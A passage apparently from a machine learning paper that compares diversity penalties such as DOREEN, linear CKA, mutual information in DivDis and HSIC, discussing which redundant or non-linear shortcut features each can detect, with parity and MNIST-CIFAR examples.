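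The diversity penalties differ in which copies of a feature they detect. DOREEN's similarity depends on the distance between two features' values, so it can treat a feature z and its negative, −z, as different, although a linear head can use either equally well. Linear CKA detects that −z is a copy of z but, like other measures based on inner products, can miss non-linear copies such as z².

Suppose the first network has three independent features, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and the background is their product, as in the parity shortcut. A second network whose only feature is z₁z₂z₃ has a CKA of 0 with the first. The penalty would therefore allow the second network to learn this feature, which would let a linear head use the non-linear shortcut.

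Mutual information, as used in DivDis, detects any statistical dependence between two heads' predictions, linear or not. However, it is computed only from these predictions, so it cannot detect repetition among features that the heads do not use.

HSIC, the measure of non-linear dependence used in concept erasure, could fill this gap, since DOREEN can work with other measures of diversity. But a stricter measure would also penalise useful features, because two features that predict the same label depend on each other through that label. In MNIST-CIFAR, a perfect digit detector and a perfect car detector have the same value on every training image, so a measure based on those values could not distinguish them.

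Measuring dependence within each class would not solve this problem. A perfect detector is constant within a class, so two exact copies of it would count as independent. Real features vary within classes, so a penalty can measure dependence between them, but much of that variation comes from properties unrelated to the label, such as the slant of a digit.

Projected gradient descent avoids the problem on MNIST-CIFAR because it compares weights instead of feature values, and the digit and the photograph occupy different pixels. D-BAT and DivDis avoid it by using unlabelled images in which the digit and the photograph indicate different classes.
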